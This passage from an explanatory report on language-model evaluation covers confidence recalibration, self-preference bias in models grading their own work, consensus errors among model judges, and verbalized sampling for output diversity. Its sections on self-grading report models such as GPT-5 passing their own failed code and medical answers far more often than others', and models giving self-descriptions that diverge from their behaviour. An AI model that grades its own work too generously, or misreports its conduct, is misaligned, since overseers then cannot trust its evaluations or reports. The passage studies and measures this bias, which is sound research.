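| 90 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The average score is 94, but only 65% of the answers are right, so the calibration error is 29 points. Answers with higher scores are still right more often, as the AUROC of 0.77 shows. The tester can therefore replace each score with the share of answers that were right at that score. A new answer with a score of 95 then gets a confidence of 70%.

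The correction leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.77. The calibration error becomes zero on these 200 questions, but only because the new values were calculated from them. The tester needs a separate set of labelled questions to measure how well the correction works.

Small groups make the new values uncertain. With four right answers out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 44%. The tester can merge neighbouring scores, or fit a smooth curve with only two unknowns, a and b:

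ln[q / (1 − q)] = a × ln[s / (1 − s)] + b

Here s is the stated confidence as a fraction and q is the recalibrated confidence. A score of 100 would make the logarithm infinite, so the tester first lowers it to a value such as 99.

Kumaran used temperature scaling on the token probabilities of multiple-choice options. This applies the temperature formula to the probabilities after the model has produced them, with a temperature chosen to fit questions with known answers. If four options have probabilities of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, a temperature of 2 lowers the first to 64%.

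Recalibration can't add information that the scores lack. If a model gives 100 to almost every answer, as Gemma 4 31B did on MMLU-Pro, the correction can only replace 100 with roughly the model's overall accuracy. The correction also applies only to the model version, prompt and kind of question it was fitted on. A value learned on easy questions will be too high for hard ones.

### Ten scores of 95

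If a model scores the same answer ten times and gives 95 each time, the score is stable but not necessarily valid. In the table above, answers with a score of 95 were right 70% of the time, and repeating the scoring would not have changed that.

Averaging repeated scores reduces only their random variation. If the scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean of ten has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The mean approaches the model's average score, which may be far from the probability that the answer is right. When Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged four stated scores, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.68, but the calibration error stayed at about 24%.

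Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, give another example of models answering consistently without agreeing on the right value. They asked 19 models to turn words such as "unlikely" into numbers, ten times for each word. Asking for an explanation as well made most models' numbers more consistent but increased the differences between models.

Scoring one fixed answer ten times, each in a fresh conversation, measures the noise in the score. Sampling ten answers and scoring each one mixes that noise with differences between the answers, so the tester should record each answer with its score.

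When a model gives conflicting answers, its confidence scores can reveal overconfidence even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. Suppose the ten answers for the little-known academic's birthday include four different dates, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, and the model scores each answer 95. At most four of the ten answers can be right, so the average score should be no higher than 40. If all ten dates match, this check sets no limit, and the tester has to look the date up.

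## Asking a model to grade its own work

Essays, advice, stories and much code have no answer key, so testers often ask a model to grade them. The grader may give a score out of ten, choose the better of two texts, or answer yes or no to each criterion on a checklist called a rubric. The model that produced the work is the easiest grader to use.

### A high score may be deserved

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, had OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, write feedback on 90 students' explanations of short programs. Nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on 30 explanations each. Three researchers then scored all the feedback out of ten without knowing who had written it. o1 averaged 8.5. The assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and only two were higher than o1's. If o1 had scored its own feedback above the typical assistant's, that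 ranking would have been correct.

Chen and colleagues also report that the model rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did, and they attribute this to self-preference, a tendency to grade one's own work higher than its quality warrants. Leniency towards all work could also produce such a gap. To tell the two apart, a tester needs both the model's and people's scores for work by several authors.

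Suppose people give a model's essays an average score of 8.5 and students' essays 7.9. If the model gives its own essays 9.5 and the students' essays 8.9, it scores both one point higher than people do, which is leniency. If it instead gives the students' essays 8.1, it scores its own essays one point higher than people do and the students' essays 0.2 points higher, so its self-preference is 0.8 points.

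### Measuring self-preference

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference in yes-or-no grading. They looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and counted how often the grader wrongly marked them as met. Their main measure is a ratio:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the grader passes) / (average share of other families' failures that it passes)

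A model family is a group of related models from one developer, such as Google's Gemma models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Leniency alone doesn't raise the ratio, because a lenient grader passes many failures by every model, which raises both shares. Good work doesn't raise it either, because only failures count.

The researchers had 12 models both write responses and grade them. On IFEval, a program can check each criterion, such as "no commas". On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test. HealthBench contains medical conversations. Its criteria were written by people, and many require judgment. There, the researchers treated the majority verdict of five large models as correct.

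The table shows the results for six of the graders. The two percentages are for LiveCodeBench.

| Grader | Own failures passed | Other families' failures passed | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 2% | 20.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 3% | 6.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 58% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
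| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 51% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6% | 8% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 graders had a ratio clearly above 1. On IFEval, 11 had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 failed only 32 IFEval criteria and marked seven of them as passed when grading itself, so the 95% interval for its ratio is wide, from 0.5 to 2.5.

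On HealthBench, six graders scored their own answers more leniently than others', four scored them more harshly, and two showed no clear difference. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more out of 100 than its general leniency would explain, which could change its place in a ranking of leading models. For Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model in the study, the excess was 10.9 points. These figures may be too low for some models, because five models voted on the correct verdicts and they included members of every family. When the researchers left each grader's own family out of the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.0 to about 1.3.

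### Subtle mistakes and shared misreadings

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench probably overstates its bias. GPT-5 wrote the best code, so its mistakes may have been harder for any grader to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared programs within groups that the 12 graders had judged, on average, with similar accuracy. Among the groups with a result for GPT-5, its ratio was about 9 in the hardest to grade, 14 to 15 in the next two, 7 in the fourth and zero in the easiest. On the 209 tests that both GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs failed, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's.

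A majority vote of five graders from different families also suggests that GPT-5's mistakes were hard to spot. The panel passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as other families' failures. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so whenever the panel passed one of GPT-5's failures, at least two other models must have been wrong.

Another possible cause is that the model misreads a programming problem, writes code for the wrong task, and later approves the code because it misreads the problem again. This repeated error would raise the ratio just as favouritism would. Researchers can correct for it by running the code, but not by hiding the author's name.

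### Length, familiarity and self-recognition

Research on self-preference has long focused on whether models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied models choosing between two texts and found that self-preference was related to a model's ability to identify its own output. Another hypothesis is that models prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations and the effect of length.

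The average ratio rose with output length on two of the three benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, it was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of each grader's own outputs and 5.3 for the longest. On HealthBench, it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and IFEval showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate.

They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of d tokens, it is

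perplexity = exp(−(1/d) × Σ ln p(token))

Familiarity alone does not explain the LiveCodeBench result, though it could account for much of the effect on HealthBench and IFEval. If it were the whole explanation, a grader would treat its own work and other models' equally predictable work alike. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The other three quarters contained too few of the graders' own outputs for a useful comparison.

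The researchers tested self-recognition by asking each grader whether it had written a given output. The table shows the average ratio for outputs it correctly identified as its own and for those it did not.

| Benchmark | Ratio when recognised | Ratio when not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The difference on LiveCodeBench is large, but it doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias. The outputs a model recognises may also be its most typical ones and may contain the mistakes it is most likely to miss. The IFEval difference is small enough to be due to chance. The tests of familiarity and self-recognition don't explain GPT-5's high ratio, because they covered only the nine graders with openly available weights.

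### Models that rate their own texts too low

Self-ratings can also be too low. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 replies to survey questions, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. The same model then rated the replies, on average 0.23 points below the intended ratings.

Most of this error was not specific to self-rating. GPT-4o also rated the same texts too low, by 0.15 points, so the two models' errors differed by only 0.08. Haiku also tended to underrate replies written by people. Of 69 such replies, it rated eight one point too low, one a point too high, and the rest correctly, for an average error of about −0.10.

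The task also differs from grading quality. The model judged how satisfied the imaginary customer was or how likely they were to buy, so a low rating didn't mean the writing was bad. It isn't obvious how a preference for the model's own style could have raised the rating.

The experiment counted a rating as correct if it matched the one the text was supposed to express, so some of the errors may have come from the writing. For example, a reply meant to express a 2 may have read like a 1. Ratings were furthest off for replies meant to express a 2, at 0.66 points too low, and about right at both ends of the scale. Vera Pichardo suggests that the higher temperature used for writing produced more vivid language than the rater expected, but did not test this.

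### Graders that agree and are wrong

A quality score, like a confidence score, can be consistent but wrong, and several models can agree on a wrong score.

The tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mentioned earlier, show that a consistency check can miss many errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked each question in several versions, for example by reordering the options or changing the wording. Keeping only results with a consistency score of at least 0.8 would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But 60% of the errors would have remained, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

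These were answers to questions rather than grades, but a grade is also an answer to a question, such as "Does this essay support its main claim?", and a model can get it wrong in the same way each time. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Krumdick and colleagues in which model judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves.

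Gemma 3 4B was clearly an invalid grader on IFEval. It marked 141 of its own 143 failures as passes, along with an average of 96% of other model families' failures. Its self-preference ratio was only 1.03 because it missed almost every failure, regardless of which model wrote the text. It still agreed with the correct verdict 89% of the time because most outputs met most criteria.

Different graders also make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all 12 models that wrote the answers had failed, so every "met" verdict was wrong. The five largest graders, one from each family, agreed more often than chance would predict. Their agreement was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the correct verdict was always "not met", the agreement beyond chance came from the graders passing the same failures.

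Model judges may also agree with a model's description of itself when people do not. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models 300 questions about their own behaviour, 30 times each. The answers were highly consistent, but their correlation with people's ratings of the models' actual responses averaged only 0.09 across five traits.

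One of the five traits was responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with its user. The models' self-descriptions on this trait correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three model judges, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. None of the model judges rated models from its own company.

This is weak evidence of a general pattern. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and was not corrected for testing several traits. Averaged over all five traits, the correlations were 0.13 with the judges and 0.09 with people. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between a model judge and a model's self-assessment as proof that either is right.

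### Choosing the best of several samples

People often draw several samples and keep the one with the highest score. If the grading model wrote all of them, a general preference for its own work can't affect the choice, because it raises every score equally. The choice is biased when the grader favours some samples over others for reasons other than quality. For example, a grader that prefers familiar text would mark down unusual answers and undo some of the variety gained by sampling. Typicality bias in human raters can have a similar effect during training.

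Suppose 60% of a model's stories use a familiar plot and 40% an unusual one, and the two kinds are equally good. The grader compares stories in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round. When a pair has one of each, the grader picks the familiar story 70% of the time.

| Stories compared | Chance that the winner has the familiar plot | Chance that two winners are of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
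| 1 (no grading) | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 70% | 58% |
| 4 | 78% | 66% |
| 8 | 85% | 74% |

Drawing more samples makes the biased grader's final choice more predictable, whereas an unbiased grader would pick a familiar plot 60% of the time however many stories it compared.

This example shows how self-grading could reduce diversity, but not how much it does. Pombal and colleagues did not measure the variety of the outputs their graders would select. Their self-recognition test is the closest evidence, because it compares outputs by the same model. On LiveCodeBench, graders gave more undeserved passes to the outputs they recognised as their own, which may also have been the more typical ones. But the outputs that got undeserved passes were failing code, which is very different from an unusual story that succeeds.

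A direct test would have a model repeatedly pick the best of ten stories, and would compare the variety of its choices with that of stories picked at random. People would also need to rate both sets without knowing which was which. A loss of variety might be worthwhile if the model's choices were clearly better, but if they were no better, the grading would only have made the stories more alike.

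A tester who wants variety can use the score only to reject poor samples, then choose at random among the rest. This reduces the effect of small differences in score, but a strongly biased grader could still score good, unusual work below the cut-off.

### Safeguards

Grading in a new conversation keeps the model's earlier reasoning and self-praise out of the prompt, and leaving out the author's name removes another possible influence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in factual answers placed in their own turn, which is a good reason to take both precautions. But self-preference still occurred when Pombal and colleagues used grading prompts that did not name the author. A model may recognise its own style, or repeat its own misreading, without being told who wrote the text.

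**Pairwise comparison in both orders.** When a grader chooses between two texts, it may favour whichever comes first. Running the comparison in both orders, and counting a tie if the winner changes, corrects for this but does not remove self-preference. Among the nine openly available graders on IFEval, this method produced considerably more self-preference than judging each output separately, perhaps because seeing both texts together makes it easier for a model to identify its own.

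**Specific criteria.** A rubric shows which criteria the grader marked as failed, so a person can check the verdict. On IFEval, grading with a rubric showed much less self-preference than pairwise comparison, but about as much as giving a single overall score. The overall score used the same list of criteria, so this comparison does not show whether a detailed rubric is better than asking for a mark out of ten without listing criteria.

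On HealthBench, self-preference was also stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria without a topic label, although the estimate for communication was very imprecise. If a program can check a criterion, the tester should use the program instead of a model.

Asking the grader to reason for longer did not reduce self-preference. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 1.0 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio showed no clear change as its reasoning effort increased.

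**Graders from other families.** A grader from another model family isn't grading its own work, but it may still favour related models, because developers sometimes train one model on text generated by another. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which graders favoured models trained on data that those graders had generated.

A panel depends less on any single grader. On LiveCodeBench, the five-family panel significantly lowered the ratio for four of its five members. GPT-5's fell from 20.2 to 4.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, no member's change was clearly different from zero. Across many possible panels, the members' accuracy mattered more than the number of families. Dropping criteria that graders often disagreed on also reduced self-preference, but it can't remove mistakes that all the graders share.

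**Having people grade a subset** is the only one of these safeguards that directly tests whether the scores match human judgments of quality. The subset should include work by other authors, because you can't tell from the model's own work alone whether it grades everything leniently or favors itself. The human graders should not know who wrote each piece. In the study by Chen and colleagues, three raters first scored three practice batches of 20, discussing their disagreements and revising the rubric after each batch. They then worked separately and used the median of their scores.

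The smaller the subset, the larger a bias must be for the test to detect it. Suppose the differences between the model's and people's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 50 pieces by the model and 50 by others, the 95% interval for self-preference extends about 0.6 points either side of the estimate, so a bias of 0.3 points could easily go unnoticed.

Simple percentage agreement can make a poor grader look good. If people accept 90% of the essays, a model that accepts every essay agrees with them 90% of the time without detecting a single bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

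kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here both kinds of agreement are 90%, so kappa is zero.

If the scores will be used to choose among creative samples, the subset should include both familiar and unusual pieces. A grader that matches human scores on familiar pieces but scores unusual ones a point lower than people do will make the selection less varied, even if its average score is close to the human average.

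## Verbalized sampling

A model with mode collapse will tell the same joke about cars each time someone asks for one. Zhang and colleagues traced mode collapse partly to people's preference for typical text and proposed a remedy that only requires changing the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several responses in one call, with a probability for each.

Zhang and colleagues released verbalized sampling in 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. One of their examples is the request "Tell me a joke about cars". With direct prompting, which asks for one response per call, all five responses were the same joke, about a car that got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road. With verbalized sampling, all five jokes were different, and one was about a sheep that drives a Lamb-orghini.

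### The prompt and its variants

The ready-made prompt for verbalized sampling has two parts. The first is a system prompt with instructions to generate five responses, each with a text and a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from either the full distribution or its tails, where every response has a probability below 0.10. The second is a user message with an ordinary request, such as one for a short story about a bear.

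The table shows how many calls each way of asking needs for 30 jokes.

| Method | Request | Calls for 30 jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | One joke | 30 |
| List prompting | Five jokes | 6 |
| Verbalized sampling, standard | Five jokes with their probabilities | 6 |
| Verbalized sampling, chain-of-thought | Think step by step, then give five jokes with their probabilities | 6 |
| Verbalized sampling, multi-turn | Five jokes with their probabilities, then five more in the same conversation, and so on | 6 |

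In the multi-turn variant, the model's earlier jokes stay in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. One very long list would need fewer calls, but Zhang and colleagues found that quality fell when they asked for too many responses at once.

A user who wants only one joke can pick one of the five at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities. Always taking the joke with the highest stated probability would tend to produce the typical one again. The user must also wait for and pay for five jokes to get one, which matters more for long stories.

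Lowering the probability threshold in the prompt increases diversity. If five responses must each have a probability below 10%, together they cover less than 50% of the distribution. With a threshold of 1%, they cover less than 5%. To comply, the model must leave out responses it considers common. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, diversity rose as the threshold fell on all three writing tasks described below. The threshold is only an instruction, and no software checks whether the model's stated probabilities are accurate.

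### One joke, a list or a distribution

Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, but that the typical response depends on what the prompt requests. Take the base model that tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After complete collapse, the model always tells joke A when asked for one joke. When asked for a list, it always gives the same list, but the list contains all three jokes, so a user who picks from it at random gets each one a third of the time. When asked for a distribution, it gives the three jokes with their probabilities. If those match the base model's, a user who picks jokes with those probabilities gets them in the original proportions.

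| Request | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Chance that two picks match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joke | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A list | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A distribution | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |

The list gives slightly more variety than the distribution here, because choosing from a fixed set gives the most variety when every item is equally likely. The argument therefore explains how verbalized sampling could reproduce the base model's proportions, but not why it would produce more variety than a list. It would do so only if asking for probabilities led the model to write different jokes.

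The proof also depends on three strong assumptions. One is that the model is completely collapsed, so that every call with the same prompt returns the same text. Direct prompting would then have a diversity score of zero, but in the creative writing tests it averaged between 11 and 30 out of 100.

The second assumption is that the list can contain every possible response. A list can include all 50 US states, but a list of five stories contains only a tiny part of the stories a model could write.

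Finally, Zhang and colleagues assume in their proof that the stated probabilities equal the base model's. They also show that if each stated probability is off by at most ε, the resulting distribution is off by at most ε too. This limits the effect of small errors but gives no reason to expect the errors to be small. Experiments are needed to show whether a stated distribution matches the base model's, because the proof shows only that a match is possible.

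### Tests on poems, stories and jokes

The researchers used 100 prompts each for continuing a poem, writing a story and telling a joke. They collected 30 responses per prompt. List prompting and verbalized sampling produced five responses per call. The diversity score is 100 times the embedding-based measure of spread described earlier.

The averages in this table come from their results for individual models, nine for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

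| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 11.4 | 22.3 | 30.0 |
| List prompting | 18.3 | 29.6 | 57.5 |
| Verbalized sampling, standard | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized sampling, chain-of-thought | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
| Verbalized sampling, multi-turn | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

The standard version was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting, but much of that gain came from asking for several responses at once. List prompting achieved 66% of the standard version's gain on poems, 59% on stories and 85% on jokes. On poems, list prompting did slightly better than the standard version for two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3.

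Verbalized sampling can also be combined with temperature changes. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and verbalized sampling kept a better balance of diversity and quality than direct or list prompting.

### The cost in quality

Some of the extra variety came from worse writing. One fairy-tale joke has Snow White leaving her prince because he was "always taking her for Grunted", which is not a recognizable pun. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the responses out of 100, and the table shows its average scores for stories.

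| Model | Direct prompting | List prompting | Verbalized sampling, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.1 | 44.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0 | 56.9 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.8 | 38.2 | 37.8 |

List prompting lowered quality by about as much as verbalized sampling did, so asking for several stories probably affects quality more than asking for probabilities. GPT-4.1 mini lost 6.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing, which fits the researchers' view that smaller models have more trouble following the longer instructions. But GPT-4.1 lost 5.2 points on stories, and on poems it lost slightly more than GPT-4.1 mini did (4.9 points versus 4.6). The chain-of-thought variant raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's poem score from 65.6 to 73.4 but lowered GPT-4.1's from 68.6 to 60.5.

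Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller ones. They compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their detailed results only partly support this claim. On poems, with the standard version of the method, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 14.8 points and Flash gained 6.2, but GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1 mini. On stories and jokes, the larger model in each pair gained slightly less than the smaller one, so a user can't assume that a more capable model will benefit more.

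### Human ratings

For each task, 30 people also rated variety by scoring pairs of responses to the same prompt from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). They judged poems on style, stories on plot, and jokes on setup and punchline.

| Task | Model | Direct prompting | List prompting | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
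| Jokes | Qwen3-235B | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

On jokes, people saw a large difference between direct prompting and the other two methods, but almost none between list prompting and verbalized sampling. Each average covers only 30 pairs. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% interval for a difference between two methods would extend about 0.46 points either side. Verbalized sampling's lead over list prompting, 0.08 for jokes and about 0.3 for poems and stories, could then easily be due to chance. Its lead on all three tasks is some evidence of a real advantage, but only one model wrote the responses for each task.

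### Variety after each stage of training

To see whether the method counteracts post-training, Zhang and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an openly available series whose developers released a version after each training stage. The series starts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, which had a diversity score of 45.4 on the poem task.

| Stage | Direct prompting | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|
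| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | About 30 |
| After DPO | 10.8 | About 30 |

DPO halved the diversity of poems from direct prompting but barely affected verbalized sampling. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, while direct prompting kept about a quarter. This is good evidence that the trained model can still produce many poems that it rarely writes when asked for a single poem.

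Verbalized sampling did not prevent the loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning, when the score fell from 45.4 to about 30. Some of that loss may be welcome, because incoherent or off-topic poems can add to a base model's variety. A score similar to the base model's also doesn't mean that the poems resemble the base model's, since two sets of poems can be equally varied and have no subject in common.

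### Questions with many answers and training data

Variety is easier to check for questions such as "Name a US state", because someone can list the valid answers. Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each and collected 100 answers per question, 20 per call. Verbalized sampling covered more of the valid answers than direct or list prompting, and nearly all of its answers were correct. The multi-turn variant had the highest coverage.

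Another experiment tested whether variety helps in training other models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition-style maths problems with each method, and Qwen3-32B solved them. The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on the problems and solutions. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% across three maths benchmarks. Training on problems from direct prompting lowered the average to 30.6%. List prompting raised it to 34.3% and standard verbalized sampling to 36.1%, with the multi-turn variant highest at 37.5%.

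Repetitive problems thus made the small models slightly worse, while varied ones made them better. But some of the varied problems were flawed. One published example involves a line from corner A of a triangle that bisects the angle at corner C, which is impossible. In another, the task is to find the probability that a random point in an equilateral triangle with sides of 6 lies less than 2 from the nearest side. Every point does, so the answer is trivially 100%. Anyone who uses the method to generate data should still check each result.

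### An independent comparison with lists

If most of the gain comes from requesting several responses, a well-written list prompt might do just as well. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested this with a prompt that asks for as many valid answers as possible. They measured diversity coverage, which combines variety with quality:

diversity coverage = (total quality of the distinct answers) / (highest total possible with the same number of answers)

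If a model gives 50 answers, and 30 of them are distinct with an average quality of 4 out of 10, its coverage is 120/500, or 24%. For questions with a fixed list of valid answers, coverage is the share of the list that the model gives.

The table shows coverage after 50 answers. The first two result columns use the researchers' own prompt format, and the last two use the original verbalized sampling format, which puts the instructions in the system prompt.

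| Questions and model | Own format, list | Own format, with probabilities | Original format, list | Original format, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| Fixed answers, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Open-ended, Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling does about as well as their list prompt, or worse. In the original format, adding probabilities helped in one case and made almost no difference in the other three. In their own format, it helped slightly in one case and hurt in three. The format often mattered more than the probabilities. For GPT-4o on the fixed-answer questions, switching from their list prompt to the original format's list lowered the result by almost 22 points, while adding probabilities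 changed it by less than 6 points in either format.

This does not directly contradict the earlier results. Zhang and colleagues asked for five jokes or stories at a time. Liu and colleagues asked for every valid answer, used a measure that penalizes low quality, and tested only two models, both older than most of those in the original study. Still, the comparison is a good reason to try a plain list first and add probabilities only if they improve the results.

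Lists have drawbacks of their own. Liu and colleagues used three methods to collect 50 answers to each of a set of real user queries. The table shows the average results for a model chosen at random from 18 open models.

| Request | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality out of 10 | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers per call | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
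| All valid answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking the model for all valid answers doubled the number of distinct answers but lowered their quality. Later answers in a list tended to be worse than earlier ones. On a second set of open-ended questions, the answers were also about 65% shorter than when the model gave one per call. A long list therefore suits brainstorming better than writing finished stories.

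### What the stated probabilities mean

A stated probability of 20% could be an estimate of how often the model would give that response, how common the response is in the training text, or what share of people would choose it. The prompt doesn't specify which, and the three can be very different.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans et al., 2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly, with 300 US airports as options. The researchers asked for a single destination 300 times and, separately, for a probability distribution over the airports about 20 times.

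| Request | Temperature | Different destinations | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One destination, 300 calls | 0.2 | 1 | 0 bits |
| One destination, 300 calls | 1.0 | 2 | 0.18 bits |
| A distribution, 20 calls | 0.2 | 35 | 3.97 bits |
| A distribution, 18 calls | 1.0 | 34 | 4.25 bits |

The researchers describe this as 35 destinations from one call against two from 300. That overstates the contrast, because the 35 were counted over all 20 calls and the two came from sampling at a higher temperature. In their main experiment, the first distribution for Indianapolis contained 19 destinations from a single call, which is still far more than one or two from 300.

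At temperature 1, the model chose Chicago O'Hare in 97% of the single-choice calls. In the stated distributions, the five most likely airports together had only 46% on average, so O'Hare's share must have been less than half the rate at which the model chose it. The stated probabilities did not predict the model's single choices.

**Frequencies in the training text.** Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the 50 US states and compared it with how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a public pretraining dataset. The KL divergence between the two was 0.12. Using natural logarithms, an even split between two answers has about the same divergence from a 73%–27% split.

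The match is fairly close, but the stated distribution was an average over ten trials, and a typical single trial would diverge at least as much. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for Claude's training text, which Anthropic has not published. And the model could do well here without any access to its pretraining distribution. It could put California and Texas first because it knows that they have many people, and populous states also appear more often in text. A harder test would use answers whose frequency in text has little to do with any fact the model could reason from.

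In the larger test, on 40 questions, verbalized sampling also brought the frequencies of answers closer to those in RedPajama. But the test measured how often each answer appeared without using the stated probabilities, so it doesn't show whether those probabilities were accurate.

**Human choices.** Zhang and colleagues compared models with people using records of conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give part of a small payment to charity. Models played the person being persuaded in 200 of these conversations. Their donations were distributed more like the real ones with verbalized sampling than with direct prompting. With verbalized sampling, GPT-4.1 matched the human distribution about as well as a small model fine-tuned on the human conversations.

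At each turn, the software chose one of the model's candidate replies. Two designs gave the best balance of quality and diversity. One used the stated probabilities to choose among five candidates, and the other left the number of candidates to the model and chose among them with equal probability. Since the second design didn't use the stated probabilities, the more human-like donations are weak evidence that those probabilities matched human behaviour.

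Stated distributions from different models also disagree too much for all of them to match people's choices. Huang, Diggans and colleagues compared Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for ones with nothing in common. Divergences between models of different sizes ranged from 0.36 to 0.50, and two sizes listed the same top five destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. Changing the traveller's details or the departure airport produced smaller divergences, from 0.13 to 0.33.

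Even so, each model was quite consistent from call to call about its most likely destinations. Anyone who wants to use a stated distribution in place of a survey therefore needs real survey answers to compare it with.

### Variety on request is not uncertainty

Verbalized sampling produces its answers in a single list, so they are not independent samples, and disagreement among them doesn't show that the model is guessing. For example, "When is Einstein's birthday?" has only one correct answer, so a model that follows an instruction to give five responses will invent the other four. The five dates will then vary as much as if the model were guessing the birthday of a little-known academic.

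The version of the prompt that asks for unlikely responses makes this worse. It requires every response to have a probability below 10%, so a model that is 99% sure of 14 March must either leave out the right date or state a false probability for it. Zhang and colleagues designed that instruction for creative work, where leaving out the most common response does no harm.

Pooled lists from many calls don't measure the model's uncertainty either, because every list includes alternatives that the model would hardly ever give if asked for a single answer.

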